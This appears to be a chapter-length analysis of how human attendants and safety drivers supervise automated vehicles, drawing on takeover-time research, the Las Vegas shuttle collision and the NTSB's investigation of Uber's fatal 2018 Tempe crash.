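Pressing the stop button made almost no difference to where the shuttle stopped. Navya had programmed the shuttle to halt 3 metres from any obstacle, and it was about 10 centimetres from that stopping point when the attendant pressed the button. The attendant described the press as a precaution.

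Pressing the button earlier might have helped by giving the truck driver more time to finish the manoeuvre or notice the shuttle. The truck closed the last 3 metres in 11 seconds, averaging about 1 km/h. At that pace it would have needed nearly a minute to reach a shuttle that had stopped 15 metres away. But the attendant could feel the shuttle slowing down as intended and had little reason to intervene then. The fixed 3-metre gap, though suitable for a parked car, was much too small for a truck that was still reversing.

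*Self-Driving Bus Crashes on its First Day in Las Vegas* (Vanian, 2017) reports that city officials wrote afterwards that the shuttle "did what it was supposed to do". It detected the truck, slowed down and stopped, as programmed. But the truck driver had expected it to stop at a "reasonable" distance, as a human driver probably would have. The truck driver had seen the shuttle coming, then looked left, where there were parked vehicles and a pedestrian in the alley, and looked right again only as the truck hit the shuttle.

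This explains why the attempts to attract the driver's attention failed. The attendant struck the window with a palm, and a passenger remarked that the driver couldn't see them. Investigators later found that parts of a stand-in for the shuttle were visible from the driver's seat through the windows and mirrors on the right, but hazard lights and waving hands are useless while the driver is looking the other way. A driver can hear a horn while looking elsewhere, and 11 seconds is plenty of time to sound one if its control is on the wall or the stop button sounds it automatically.

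Driving out of the way would have taken longer. The attendant would have had to fetch the controller, switch to manual mode, check that the road behind was clear and back away. If the Arma's button latched, as ISO requires of machinery, the attendant would also have had to reset it first. Even a slow walking pace would have outrun the truck, but the attendant had only 11 seconds to complete all these steps.

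The attendant had driven 40-foot coaches for about three years and had trained on the shuttle with Navya's engineers. The attendant believed manual mode was not for emergencies, which was also the policy of Keolis, the company operating the shuttle. But when Keolis applied to import the shuttle, it had told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that the vehicle was fully equipped for manual operation and that trained staff would be in a position to take control if needed. A regulator could reasonably have taken this to include emergencies.

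The NTSB found that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control and that this contributed to the collision, which directly contradicts Keolis' assurance. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Releases Results of Investigation Into Collision* (2019), the NTSB would not normally have investigated such a minor collision but did so because the vehicle was highly automated. One of its aims was to examine the operator's role.

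Keolis' later rule that attendants keep the controller at hand was a simple and sensible way to keep the horn within reach. But the NTSB does not report that Keolis also began training attendants to drive out of danger, or that it dropped its policy that manual mode was not for emergencies. Without such a change, an attendant facing another reversing truck could have sounded the horn at once, but would still have had only a few seconds to decide whether to break company policy by using manual mode.

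## Is there enough time for a person to act?

The attendant in Las Vegas had 11 seconds to act, but the shuttle had already stopped and the truck was barely moving. A person in a moving vehicle that fails to brake often has much less time. In the worked example below, a city bus reaches the obstacle 3.7 seconds after it should have started to slow down, and the person supervising it needs part of that time to realise that it isn't slowing down.

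### From noticing to braking

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, divide a takeover into perceiving a signal, processing it, choosing a response, getting hands and feet into position, and acting. Somebody supervising a driving system must also judge whether the vehicle is about to solve the problem by itself. The full sequence is then:

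1. noticing the hazard
2. judging that the vehicle will not deal with it
3. deciding whether to brake, steer or do something else
4. moving a hand or foot to the control
5. waiting for the brakes to take hold

The first four steps make up the response time, but the vehicle keeps moving during all five.

In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to perceive and process the request to take over. A safety driver whose foot hovers over the brake pedal skips most of this movement, but an attendant who is helping a passenger may have to cross the cabin to reach a button.

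A remote operator also loses time while the camera picture travels to the control centre and the command travels back. Companies reported one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds to Senator Markey's office. At those delays, a bus travelling at 40 km/h covers between 2 and 7 metres during the round trip.

The brakes also take time. Neel, Darwesh and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Shuttles for Last-Mile Connectivity*, tested a small electric shuttle at Texas A&M University. Under full braking from 3 metres per second (10.8 km/h), it stopped in 0.8 seconds and 1.6 metres. If it had braked at a constant rate for the full 0.8 seconds, it would have stopped in 1.2 metres. A delay of about a quarter of a second before the brakes took hold could explain the extra 0.4 metres, although the published figures are too coarse to be sure.

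Hu and Tang (2020), in *Modeling and Development of Operation Guidelines for Leader-Follower Autonomous Truck-Mounted Attenuator Vehicles*, report tests of an actual stop button. It controlled a driverless truck that follows a road maintenance truck and shields it from rear-end crashes. A technician in the lead truck pressed the button three times at each of two speeds:

| Speed | Time to stop | Distance to stop |
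|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 1.6 to 1.8 seconds | 3.5 to 6.2 metres |
| 15 mph (24 km/h) | 1.8 to 2.1 seconds | 8.1 to 11.3 metres |

Hu and Tang trusted the times more than the distances, which varied nearly twofold at the lower speed. Six presses on one truck are too few to support firm conclusions about other vehicles. The technician also knew that each test was coming, so these figures don't account for the time a person would need in a real emergency to notice the problem, judge it and decide to act.

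### Waiting for the vehicle to brake

A driver who sees a stopped van ahead brakes, but a supervisor has good reason to wait. The vehicle has probably braked for many vans before, and pressing the stop button at every obstacle would make the service unusable. The supervisor therefore often starts to react only after the vehicle has failed to slow down where it normally would, which leaves less time to stop.

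*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* used a driving simulator to compare people driving themselves with people supervising a Level 2 system. The supervisors made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later, with less time left before a collision. Most people driving themselves acted before the hazard forced them to.

The stopping-distance formula already used for the two Stavanger vehicles shows what such a delay costs:

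d = vt + v²/(2a)

As before, v is the speed and a the deceleration, but t is now the whole delay before the brakes act. If the obstacle is a distance D ahead, the deceleration needed to stop in time is

a = v²/(2(D − vt))

In this illustrative example, a bus travels at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) and normally brakes at a comfortable 1.5 m/s², so it must start braking about 41 metres from an obstacle to stop in time. The table gives the deceleration needed, in m/s², if the bus fails to brake at that point and a person makes it brake later. It repeats the calculation for a shuttle at 12 km/h.

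| Delay after the bus or shuttle should have braked | Bus at 40 km/h, 41 m away | Shuttle at 12 km/h, 41 m away | Shuttle at 12 km/h, 3.7 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| 1 second | 2.1 | 0.15 | 15 (impossible) |
| 1.5 seconds | 2.5 | 0.15 | Already hit the obstacle |
| 2.5 seconds | 4.6 | 0.17 | Already hit the obstacle |
| 3 seconds | 7.9 | 0.18 | Already hit the obstacle |

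If the person on the bus hesitates for 1.5 seconds, braking at about 2.5 metres per second squared can still prevent the collision. That is slightly more than Jenssen and Moen's threshold for hard braking in a shuttle. Another 1.5 seconds of hesitation raises the required deceleration far more than the first 1.5 seconds did, to 7.9 metres per second squared, which is about four times the threshold and more than a bus carrying standing passengers can safely use. If the brakes take another quarter of a second to build up, the bus needs about 12, which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

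Late braking can still reduce the harm. A bus that brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared after a 3-second delay hits the obstacle at about 33 km/h instead of 40.

How long a shuttle attendant has to act depends on when they recognise the problem. At 12 km/h, an attendant who recognises it 41 metres away has more than 12 seconds. But a shuttle that brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared does not need to start braking until it is 3.7 metres from the obstacle, and an attendant who waits until then has 1.1 seconds before the collision. Full braking takes about 2 metres, an estimate scaled up from measurements by Neel and colleagues, so that attendant has about half a second to press the button.

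If a vehicle fails to brake at its normal braking point, it will collide v/(2a) later, where v is its speed and a is its normal deceleration. This time is shorter for slower vehicles and for those that normally brake hard. A low speed therefore gives the attendant more time only if the shuttle normally starts braking early or the attendant acts without waiting to see whether it brakes. The Las Vegas shuttle began to brake 30 metres from the truck, early enough that an attendant would have had time to notice if it had not. Braking early and gently, usually done for comfort, also gives an attendant time to notice a failure and act.

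A low speed also makes a crash much less likely to kill somebody if the person fails to stop the vehicle in time. At 12 km/h, a vehicle has about one-eleventh of the kinetic energy it has at 40 km/h.

### Responses to a takeover request

A takeover request removes most of the uncertainty about whether the vehicle will handle the situation, because the request is a warning that it won't. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request or a critical event until the person brakes, steers or presses a button.

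Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants and obtained 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. To find out what made people faster or slower, the researchers compared conditions within the same experiments:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A lot of time available, compared with little | +1.35 s |
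| Holding a phone or other device, compared with not | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and without another task | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request only | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer experiments each. Practice shortens takeovers, and a bus at 40 km/h travels 11 metres every second, so it is worth having safety drivers rehearse takeovers before they supervise a bus on the road. Because of this practice effect, experiments in which each participant takes over several times will underestimate how long a takeover takes in a first real emergency.

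Drivers who have more time to act use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat, so a slow response may only mean that they were not in a hurry. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reviewed earlier experiments in which drivers with 3 seconds to act took 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers with 7 seconds took 3.04.

Eriksson and Stanton then tested 26 drivers in a simulator without time pressure. The drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the driving system until it asked them to take over. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At the simulated speed of 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in the shortest of those times and 800 metres in the longest. A driving system that plans to hand over at a motorway exit must therefore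 ask well in advance, though the results don't show that anyone would take 25 seconds to avoid a crash.

Researchers have not settled how early a vehicle should warn a driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommendations between 5 and 15 seconds. From ten of the studies, they calculated that the recommended time was on average 6 seconds longer than the typical takeover time of 2.65 seconds. To give that much warning, a bus at 40 km/h would have to recognise about 96 metres ahead that it needs a person to take over. If the warning comes much earlier, a driver who sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm.

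Professional safety drivers respond faster than most participants in these experiments. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed reports that companies testing in California had to file with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact times for 652 system failures between September 2014 and November 2015. Their safety drivers took control after 0.83 and 0.84 seconds on average. Other companies gave only upper limits, such as "less than one second", or no times.

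These drivers had trained for the job and were already supposed to be watching the road. The measurement also favoured them because it started when the vehicle alerted them to the failure, which left out the time needed to discover that something was wrong. Shuttle attendants may be slower even after an alert, since they have passengers to look after and may not have their hands on a control.

Reaction times varied more in later reports. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers, in which company averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The differences may reflect the drivers, the vehicles or how each company kept its records. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), reaction times were available in the California reports for 2015 to 2017, and researchers expected them to lengthen as safety drivers came to trust the vehicles. Dixit and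 colleagues had already found longer reaction times at higher mileages.

### Responses to a silent failure

If the vehicle does not ask the person to take over, the person has to notice that it is failing to react. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers in real cars on a test track. In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable driving system for half an hour while following another car. The car ahead then suddenly left the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. The driving system did not react, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it.

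*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs from video what those 76 drivers did. The car was travelling at up to 70 km/h, and a second driver in the back seat played the part of the driving system. The object first came into view over a crest about 11 seconds before the car would reach it, but the car ahead then hid it until about 3 seconds before.

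The typical driver visibly reacted to something unexpected about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, but started steering only 1 to 2 seconds before. Some of that delay was unavoidable because the drivers could not see the object for several seconds. But most of those who crashed noticed it and still acted late or not at all. A third of them never put a hand on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

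Pipkorn and colleagues do not call this a silent failure, because the drivers had been told that the system might not react to objects in the lane. But it is hard for a driver to tell it from a silent failure. The result is more worrying because these drivers knew about the limitation and had encountered it within half an hour of starting to drive.

The drivers' expectations mattered more than whether they had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to do so crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to. Of the 46 drivers who said they had high trust that the system would handle the situation, 21 crashed. None of the 26 with low trust did. The drivers rated their trust after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their answers. But 95 percent of those who crashed also said they had expected the system to act.

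Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the delay to what drivers expect to see. An object looks larger as a car approaches it, and a driver acts when it grows faster than expected. A driver who expects the car to brake at any moment will accept more of this growth before acting. This explanation fits an earlier experiment they cite. When the car ahead braked, drivers whose adaptive cruise control had failed without warning braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, who knew their own car would not slow down by itself.

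Most of the drivers on the track who avoided the object steered around it, which an attendant with only a stop button cannot do. The typical high-trust driver began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, when the car was about 21 metres away. Stopping within that distance from 70 km/h would require braking at almost 9 metres per second squared. An attendant who pressed a stop button at the same moment would probably have hit the object.

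Drivers do much better when the car asks them in time to take over. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports that nobody crashed in the same kind of event when the car had issued a takeover request beforehand. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the warning itself, because these drivers also had a different role. They had been using a system that did not need supervision, so the request gave them more time and also marked a clear change of responsibility. Even after taking over, drivers looked at the road less than in ordinary driving for up to 15 seconds.

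In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, people took over more slowly without a request than with one when both conditions were compared within the same experiment. Across all experiments, average takeover times were slightly shorter without a request (2.40 seconds) than with one (2.75 seconds). But experiments with requests more often used Level 3 systems or higher, whose users did not have to watch the road and were often busy with something else.

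When a car is closing in on the vehicle ahead, the time left before a collision often keeps shrinking after the driver takes over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers on ordinary roads from 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing in on a vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 percent of these cases, the time to collision (the time until the two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average low point came about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

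Some of this is unavoidable, because a car keeps closing in until it has slowed to the speed of the vehicle ahead. Even so, the danger is not over as soon as the human has control. At 40 km/h, a bus would travel up to 13 metres in those 1.2 seconds.

Wang and Zhou also modelled how the drivers braked after taking over and applied the model to the moments before each takeover. Takeovers were more likely when the system had let the gap close faster than the modelled human would have. Drivers apparently compare the system with their own habits, which helps when it brakes later than they would. But if it always brakes late, they may get used to it and stop treating late braking as a reason to take over. The dataset cannot show whether this happens because, like the Stavanger percentages, it leaves out cases where drivers should have taken over but didn't.

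Safety drivers catch some failures that come without an alert, but not all. Google reported 69 occasions in about 424,000 miles when safety required its drivers to take over without an alert, according to Dixit and colleagues. The company simulated what would have happened if the drivers had not taken over and concluded that 13 of these occasions would have ended in a collision. In February 2016, shortly after that reporting period, a Google car in automated mode hit a vehicle that it had wrongly predicted would give way, and the safety driver did not prevent the collision. California defined reaction time as starting with an alert, so the official reaction times don't measure how quickly drivers responded to failures without one.

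### Why the slowest responders matter most

One person's quick response does not make up for another's late one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 out of 100 safety drivers act after 1 second and one acts after 5. Their average is 1.04 seconds, and the bus in the example crashes once. If all 100 act after 2 seconds, the average is almost twice as long, but nobody crashes if the bus can brake at 3.3 metres per second squared.

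Real takeover times are uneven in the same way. Liang and colleagues found that they typically have a long tail of slow responses, with a noticeable share of people needing much longer than the average. In the Californian figures, Google and Mercedes-Benz had almost the same average, but their standard deviations, which measure how widely the times spread, were 0.53 and 0.90 seconds. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for data with a long tail, one response in a hundred took longer than about 2.7 seconds at Google and 4.4 seconds at Mercedes-Benz.

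For the example bus, a delay of 2.7 seconds requires braking at about 5.5 metres per second squared. With a delay of 4.4 seconds, the bus hits the obstacle before it starts braking. The calculation shows how two groups with the same average delay can offer very different protection, but it depends on the assumed distribution, and two companies' records from 2015 cannot represent all safety drivers.

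Average takeover times can also leave out the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues point out that participants who never responded have no takeover time, so the average excludes them. In the test-track study near Gothenburg, leaving out the drivers who never steered would have made the group look faster and removed many of the crashes from the data.

The average is still somewhat useful, because Zhang and colleagues found that groups with longer average times also tended to have a wider spread of times. But they warn that their results cannot show how much time is safe, because accidents may come from extremely rare delays, such as a driver falling asleep.

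AASHTO, the association of US state highway officials, recommends that road engineers design for a brake reaction time of 2.5 seconds. Hu and Tang note that at least 90 percent of drivers react faster than this. With a 2.5-second delay, the example bus would have to brake at 4.6 metres per second squared. The recommendation is for ordinary drivers, who, unlike supervisors, have no reason to wait to see whether the vehicle will brake by itself. An operator who assumes that a supervisor will always act within one second is therefore expecting a faster reaction than road engineers expect from ordinary drivers.

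### What simulators can and cannot show

Nearly all the experiments in the meta-analysis took place in simulators, and only five used a real car. Simulators let researchers put many people through the same near-collision without hurting anyone. They are good at showing which of two conditions makes people slower. For example, the finding that holding a phone delays a takeover probably also applies on the road.

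The number of seconds is less certain. People in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, so they may respond more slowly or take more risks. Simulated motion and images can also differ from those in a real vehicle. But participants also know that researchers are watching them, and they may expect something to happen, which could make them quicker or more careful.

More realistic equipment does not seem to change the average takeover time much. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between simple simulators and the most realistic group, which included the real cars. But that group had so few real cars that the comparison mainly shows that simple and realistic simulators produce similar takeover times.

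Pipkorn's experiments on a test track and public roads did not confirm the severe delays that simulator studies had found after automated driving. Pipkorn's drivers received clear requests to take over, often well before any hazard appeared, so using real cars may explain only part of the difference. The 28 percent of drivers who crashed on the track without a request were also in a real car, so the danger of waiting too long is not limited to simulators.

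Simulator and test-track studies don't reproduce how rarely a person has to take over from a good driving system. Eriksson and Stanton's participants received a request every 30 to 45 seconds, and the drivers near Gothenburg encountered their obstacle after half an hour. By late 2015, Google was reporting about one takeover per 5,600 miles, so a safety driver could work for weeks before having to react to anything.

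## Can a person keep watching a system that rarely fails?

Safety drivers now go much longer between takeovers than Google's did in 2015. Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report disengagements, in which a person takes over from the driving system. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026) lists the figures for 2025. The table converts them into working time, assuming an average speed of 20 mph and a 40-hour work week.

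| Company | Miles per disengagement | Driving time between disengagements | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 60,682 | 3,034 hours | About a year and a half |
| Waymo | 19,234 | 962 hours | About five and a half months |
| Nuro | 646 | 32 hours | Four days |

Nuro's driving system needed help far more often than the other two, a result that Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, finds frightening. But Nuro's safety drivers have a good reason to stay alert, because they can expect to take over about once a week. A Zoox driver could go more than a year without taking over, and even then the takeover might not be an emergency.

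### Why attention fades

Vigilance decline is a drop in a person's ability to notice rare events the longer they keep watch. It can set in within a single shift, with or without automation. Automation complacency develops when a person has seen the machine work many times and so checks it less. A break can restore vigilance, but a rested driver still remembers the hundreds of uneventful trips that led to the complacency.

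The problem long predates self-driving cars. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the first irony, that a more advanced control system makes the operator's contribution more crucial. The automation handles ordinary conditions and leaves the operator with the abnormal ones, which are usually harder. The operator is also badly prepared for them. Manual operators in process plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the equipment was doing. An operator who must take over from automation immediately has no time for this.

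*Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on the paper, applies another of its arguments to self-driving cars. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens, and concluded that nobody can do the basic job of monitoring for unlikely abnormalities. That may be too strong for a safety driver, because much more happens on a city street than on a dial that never moves, but the driving system's mistakes, which the driver is watching for, are just as rare.

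Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a PC flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They did the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants and alternated between the two every 10 minutes for others.

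After about 20 minutes, the people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures. This differs slightly from the common claim that better automation makes worse supervisors, because some people in the constant group had an unreliable routine. Participants apparently kept checking when they could not predict how well the automation would work. A mature driving system rarely fails and behaves much the same from day to day, so neither frequent failures nor unpredictability gives its supervisor a reason to check.

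When participants only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. An early study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, also did not find the expected complacency. Its participants monitored simulated air traffic with a computer aid that sometimes missed possible conflicts between aircraft, and they were no worse at spotting those conflicts than people without the aid. Complacency is therefore not inevitable, and a person with a single task may resist it for a while. But failures in a laboratory come within minutes or hours, so neither experiment can show how well someone monitors a system that has not failed for six months.

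Experience and training don't solve the problem either. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice cannot overcome it. The review also examined automation bias, in which people miss a problem because an automated aid did not flag it, or follow the aid when it is wrong. Training and instructions do not prevent this bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. In *Ironies of Automation* (2017), Strauch, a retired NTSB investigator, revisited Bainbridge's paper and found the issues it raised still unresolved more than three decades later.

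Better automation can still make the vehicle safer overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driving system makes 100 dangerous mistakes in a million kilometres and its safety drivers miss 5 percent of them, which causes five crashes. An improved system makes only 10 such mistakes over the same distance. If the drivers now miss 30 percent, there are three crashes. If they miss half, there are five, the same number as before the improvement. A company that still assumes a 5 percent miss rate would expect one crash in two million kilometres.

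### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its safety driver had looked down for about five seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cabin video.

Uber had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo XC90. At 9:58 p.m. the car was on the second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, travelling at about 45 mph on a road with street lights. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, a total of more than 800 miles.

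| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes the classification to "bicycle" | Still looking down |
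| 1.5 | Changes it to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes it back to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path, and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking, without an alert | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel to the left |

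The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed by a few miles per hour for a planned right turn. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The driving system detected Herzberg early enough but never correctly predicted her path. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that a "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along its lane and that an "other" would stay where it was. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

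Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the safety driver could take over. But the software did not warn the driver that the second had begun. If braking within the car's limits could no longer prevent a crash, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

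Those limits mattered as much as the pause. The software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. It needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, but impact was only 1.2 seconds away. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, a car that began braking at that point within these limits would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

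Uber therefore depended on Vasquez to prevent the crash. Safety drivers had to watch the road with their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. But Uber expected them to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified something, so even a driver who followed these instructions would have had a reason to wait.

Vasquez had looked down towards the console for nearly 11 minutes, 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The cabin camera recorded 23 such glances in the three minutes before the crash, seven of which lasted at least 3 seconds. On the previous lap, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reports that the recordings also showed Vasquez occasionally yawning and singing.

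Yet Vasquez had responded quickly to a warning on the same trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, the driving system signaled that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took over 3 seconds later. The system gave no warning of the later failure until 0.2 seconds before impact.

### How long an attentive driver would have had

The NTSB estimated that an attentive safety driver would have had 1.9 to 3.5 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to stop. The lower figure is measured from when the car came out of a curve, 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact. Drivers in a curve tend to look along their own lane, so even a careful one might not have seen Herzberg earlier. The upper figure is measured from when the radar first detected her, at 350 feet (107 metres).

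Both figures seem too low. They are close to the time to impact minus the car's full stopping time of 2.1 seconds. But a car that brakes steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time, so the driver can start braking later.

The following calculation is not the NTSB's, although it uses the NTSB's distances, its speed of 44 mph (v = 19.7 m/s) and its braking rate of 0.92 g (a = 9.0 m/s²). If the car is a distance D from the point of impact, the longest delay that still lets it stop is

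t = (D − v²/2a) / v

The braking distance, v²/2a, is about 21 metres.

| Starting point | Distance | NTSB's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car leaves the curve | 74 m | 1.9 s | 2.7 s |
| The radar detects Herzberg | 107 m | 3.5 s | 4.3 s |

The extra 0.8 seconds matters because highway engineers in the United States allow drivers 2.5 seconds to react. A driver who took that long would have had just enough time to stop according to the recalculated figure, but not according to the NTSB's lower one.

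A driver who reacted more slowly could still have reduced the harm. If the driver had reacted 3 seconds after the curve, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 24 mph instead of 39. But when Vasquez looked up, about a second before impact, the car needed about 20 metres to stop and had about 18, so even instant braking could not have prevented the collision.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Green rejects the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Green, who has worked as an expert witness, argues that few people supervising a reliable car would have reacted in time. It was dark, Herzberg wore dark clothes, and her bicycle had no reflectors facing the car. Few drivers expect someone to walk into their path so far from a junction.

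The police test of how far away a driver could see her does not settle this, because the officer who spotted a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) was driving the crash car at 5 mph and taking part in a visibility test. The test-track experiments near Gothenburg also support Green's doubts. Drivers there who trusted the system typically began to steer only about a second before reaching the object. In Tempe, full braking could have stopped the car in time only if it began when the car was at least 1.1 seconds away from her.

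But Green goes too far in concluding that looking away had no effect on the outcome. Someone watching the road would have had some chance of stopping and a better chance of hitting Herzberg at a lower speed. The operator lost nearly all chance of either by looking at the console until a second before impact.

### Personal fault and system design

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight.

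The case against Vasquez rests mainly on the phone. Uber banned phone use in its test cars. Cabin video showed Vasquez putting a phone in the console about 15 minutes before the drive, and a streaming company's records showed a television show playing throughout the trip. Vigilance decline cannot explain a choice made before the drive started. Vasquez first told investigators that the distraction was the tablet used to report problems with the driving system, but the tablet's log showed no interaction at the time.

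Vasquez's lawyers later gave a different account, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). They said Vasquez had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone, while the show played on a personal phone on the passenger seat. If so, Vasquez was distracted by work, which would make Uber more responsible for the distraction, though the danger to Herzberg was the same.

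Uber had also removed several safeguards that could have made up for a distracted driver. Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second employee, who used a laptop to log unusual events. Uber then had the safety driver do the logging on a simpler tablet, so that it could put more cars on the road. A second employee could have seen Herzberg or noticed the phone. Uber also relied partly on employees to report colleagues who broke the rules, but when a driver worked alone, no colleague was in the car to see it happen.

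Uber also had a camera pointing at the driver but rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber therefore knew before the crash that drivers were breaking the rule, but these cases do not show how common phone use was, because managers usually checked the video only after somebody had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video. Vasquez had no disciplinary record and had received a reward for overall performance in the last quarter of 2017.

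The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's engineers switched off whenever their driving system was in control. The Volvo's radar could have interfered with Uber's, and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The carmaker's system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the 20 variations, the car slowed enough for Herzberg to get out of its way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

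Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo had also designed the system to respond to pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, and the crash car was going slightly faster. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a standard XC90, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber and Volvo had resolved both the radar conflict and the braking conflict.

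Green argues that the NTSB contradicted itself when it described complacency as a normal response to Uber's setup and then named the driver as the cause. Uber had months to plan for a predictable lapse, while Vasquez had seconds to react. Green also considers "automation complacency" circular, since investigators infer it from the crash and then use it to explain the crash.

The objection that complacency is a circular explanation has some force in a single case, because nobody can observe complacency directly in one driver. It does not apply to the laboratory work, in which Parasuraman and colleagues changed the automation's behaviour and measured how many failures people missed. Their experiments make it reasonable to expect some safety drivers to stop watching, even if nobody can prove why a particular one did.

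Vasquez broke an important rule, but Uber's system was also poorly designed. With 254 safety drivers in Tempe alone, the company had to expect that one of them would eventually break that rule, and it had very little protection when that happened. Changing the company's system would do more to prevent the next crash than punishing one driver.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber as a company and charged only the driver, Vasquez. Vasquez was originally charged with negligent homicide but pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, as Newsday reports, and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. The defence answered that Uber had made an eventual crash inevitable by removing the second employee. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, there was no trial to test how much of the blame belonged to Uber.

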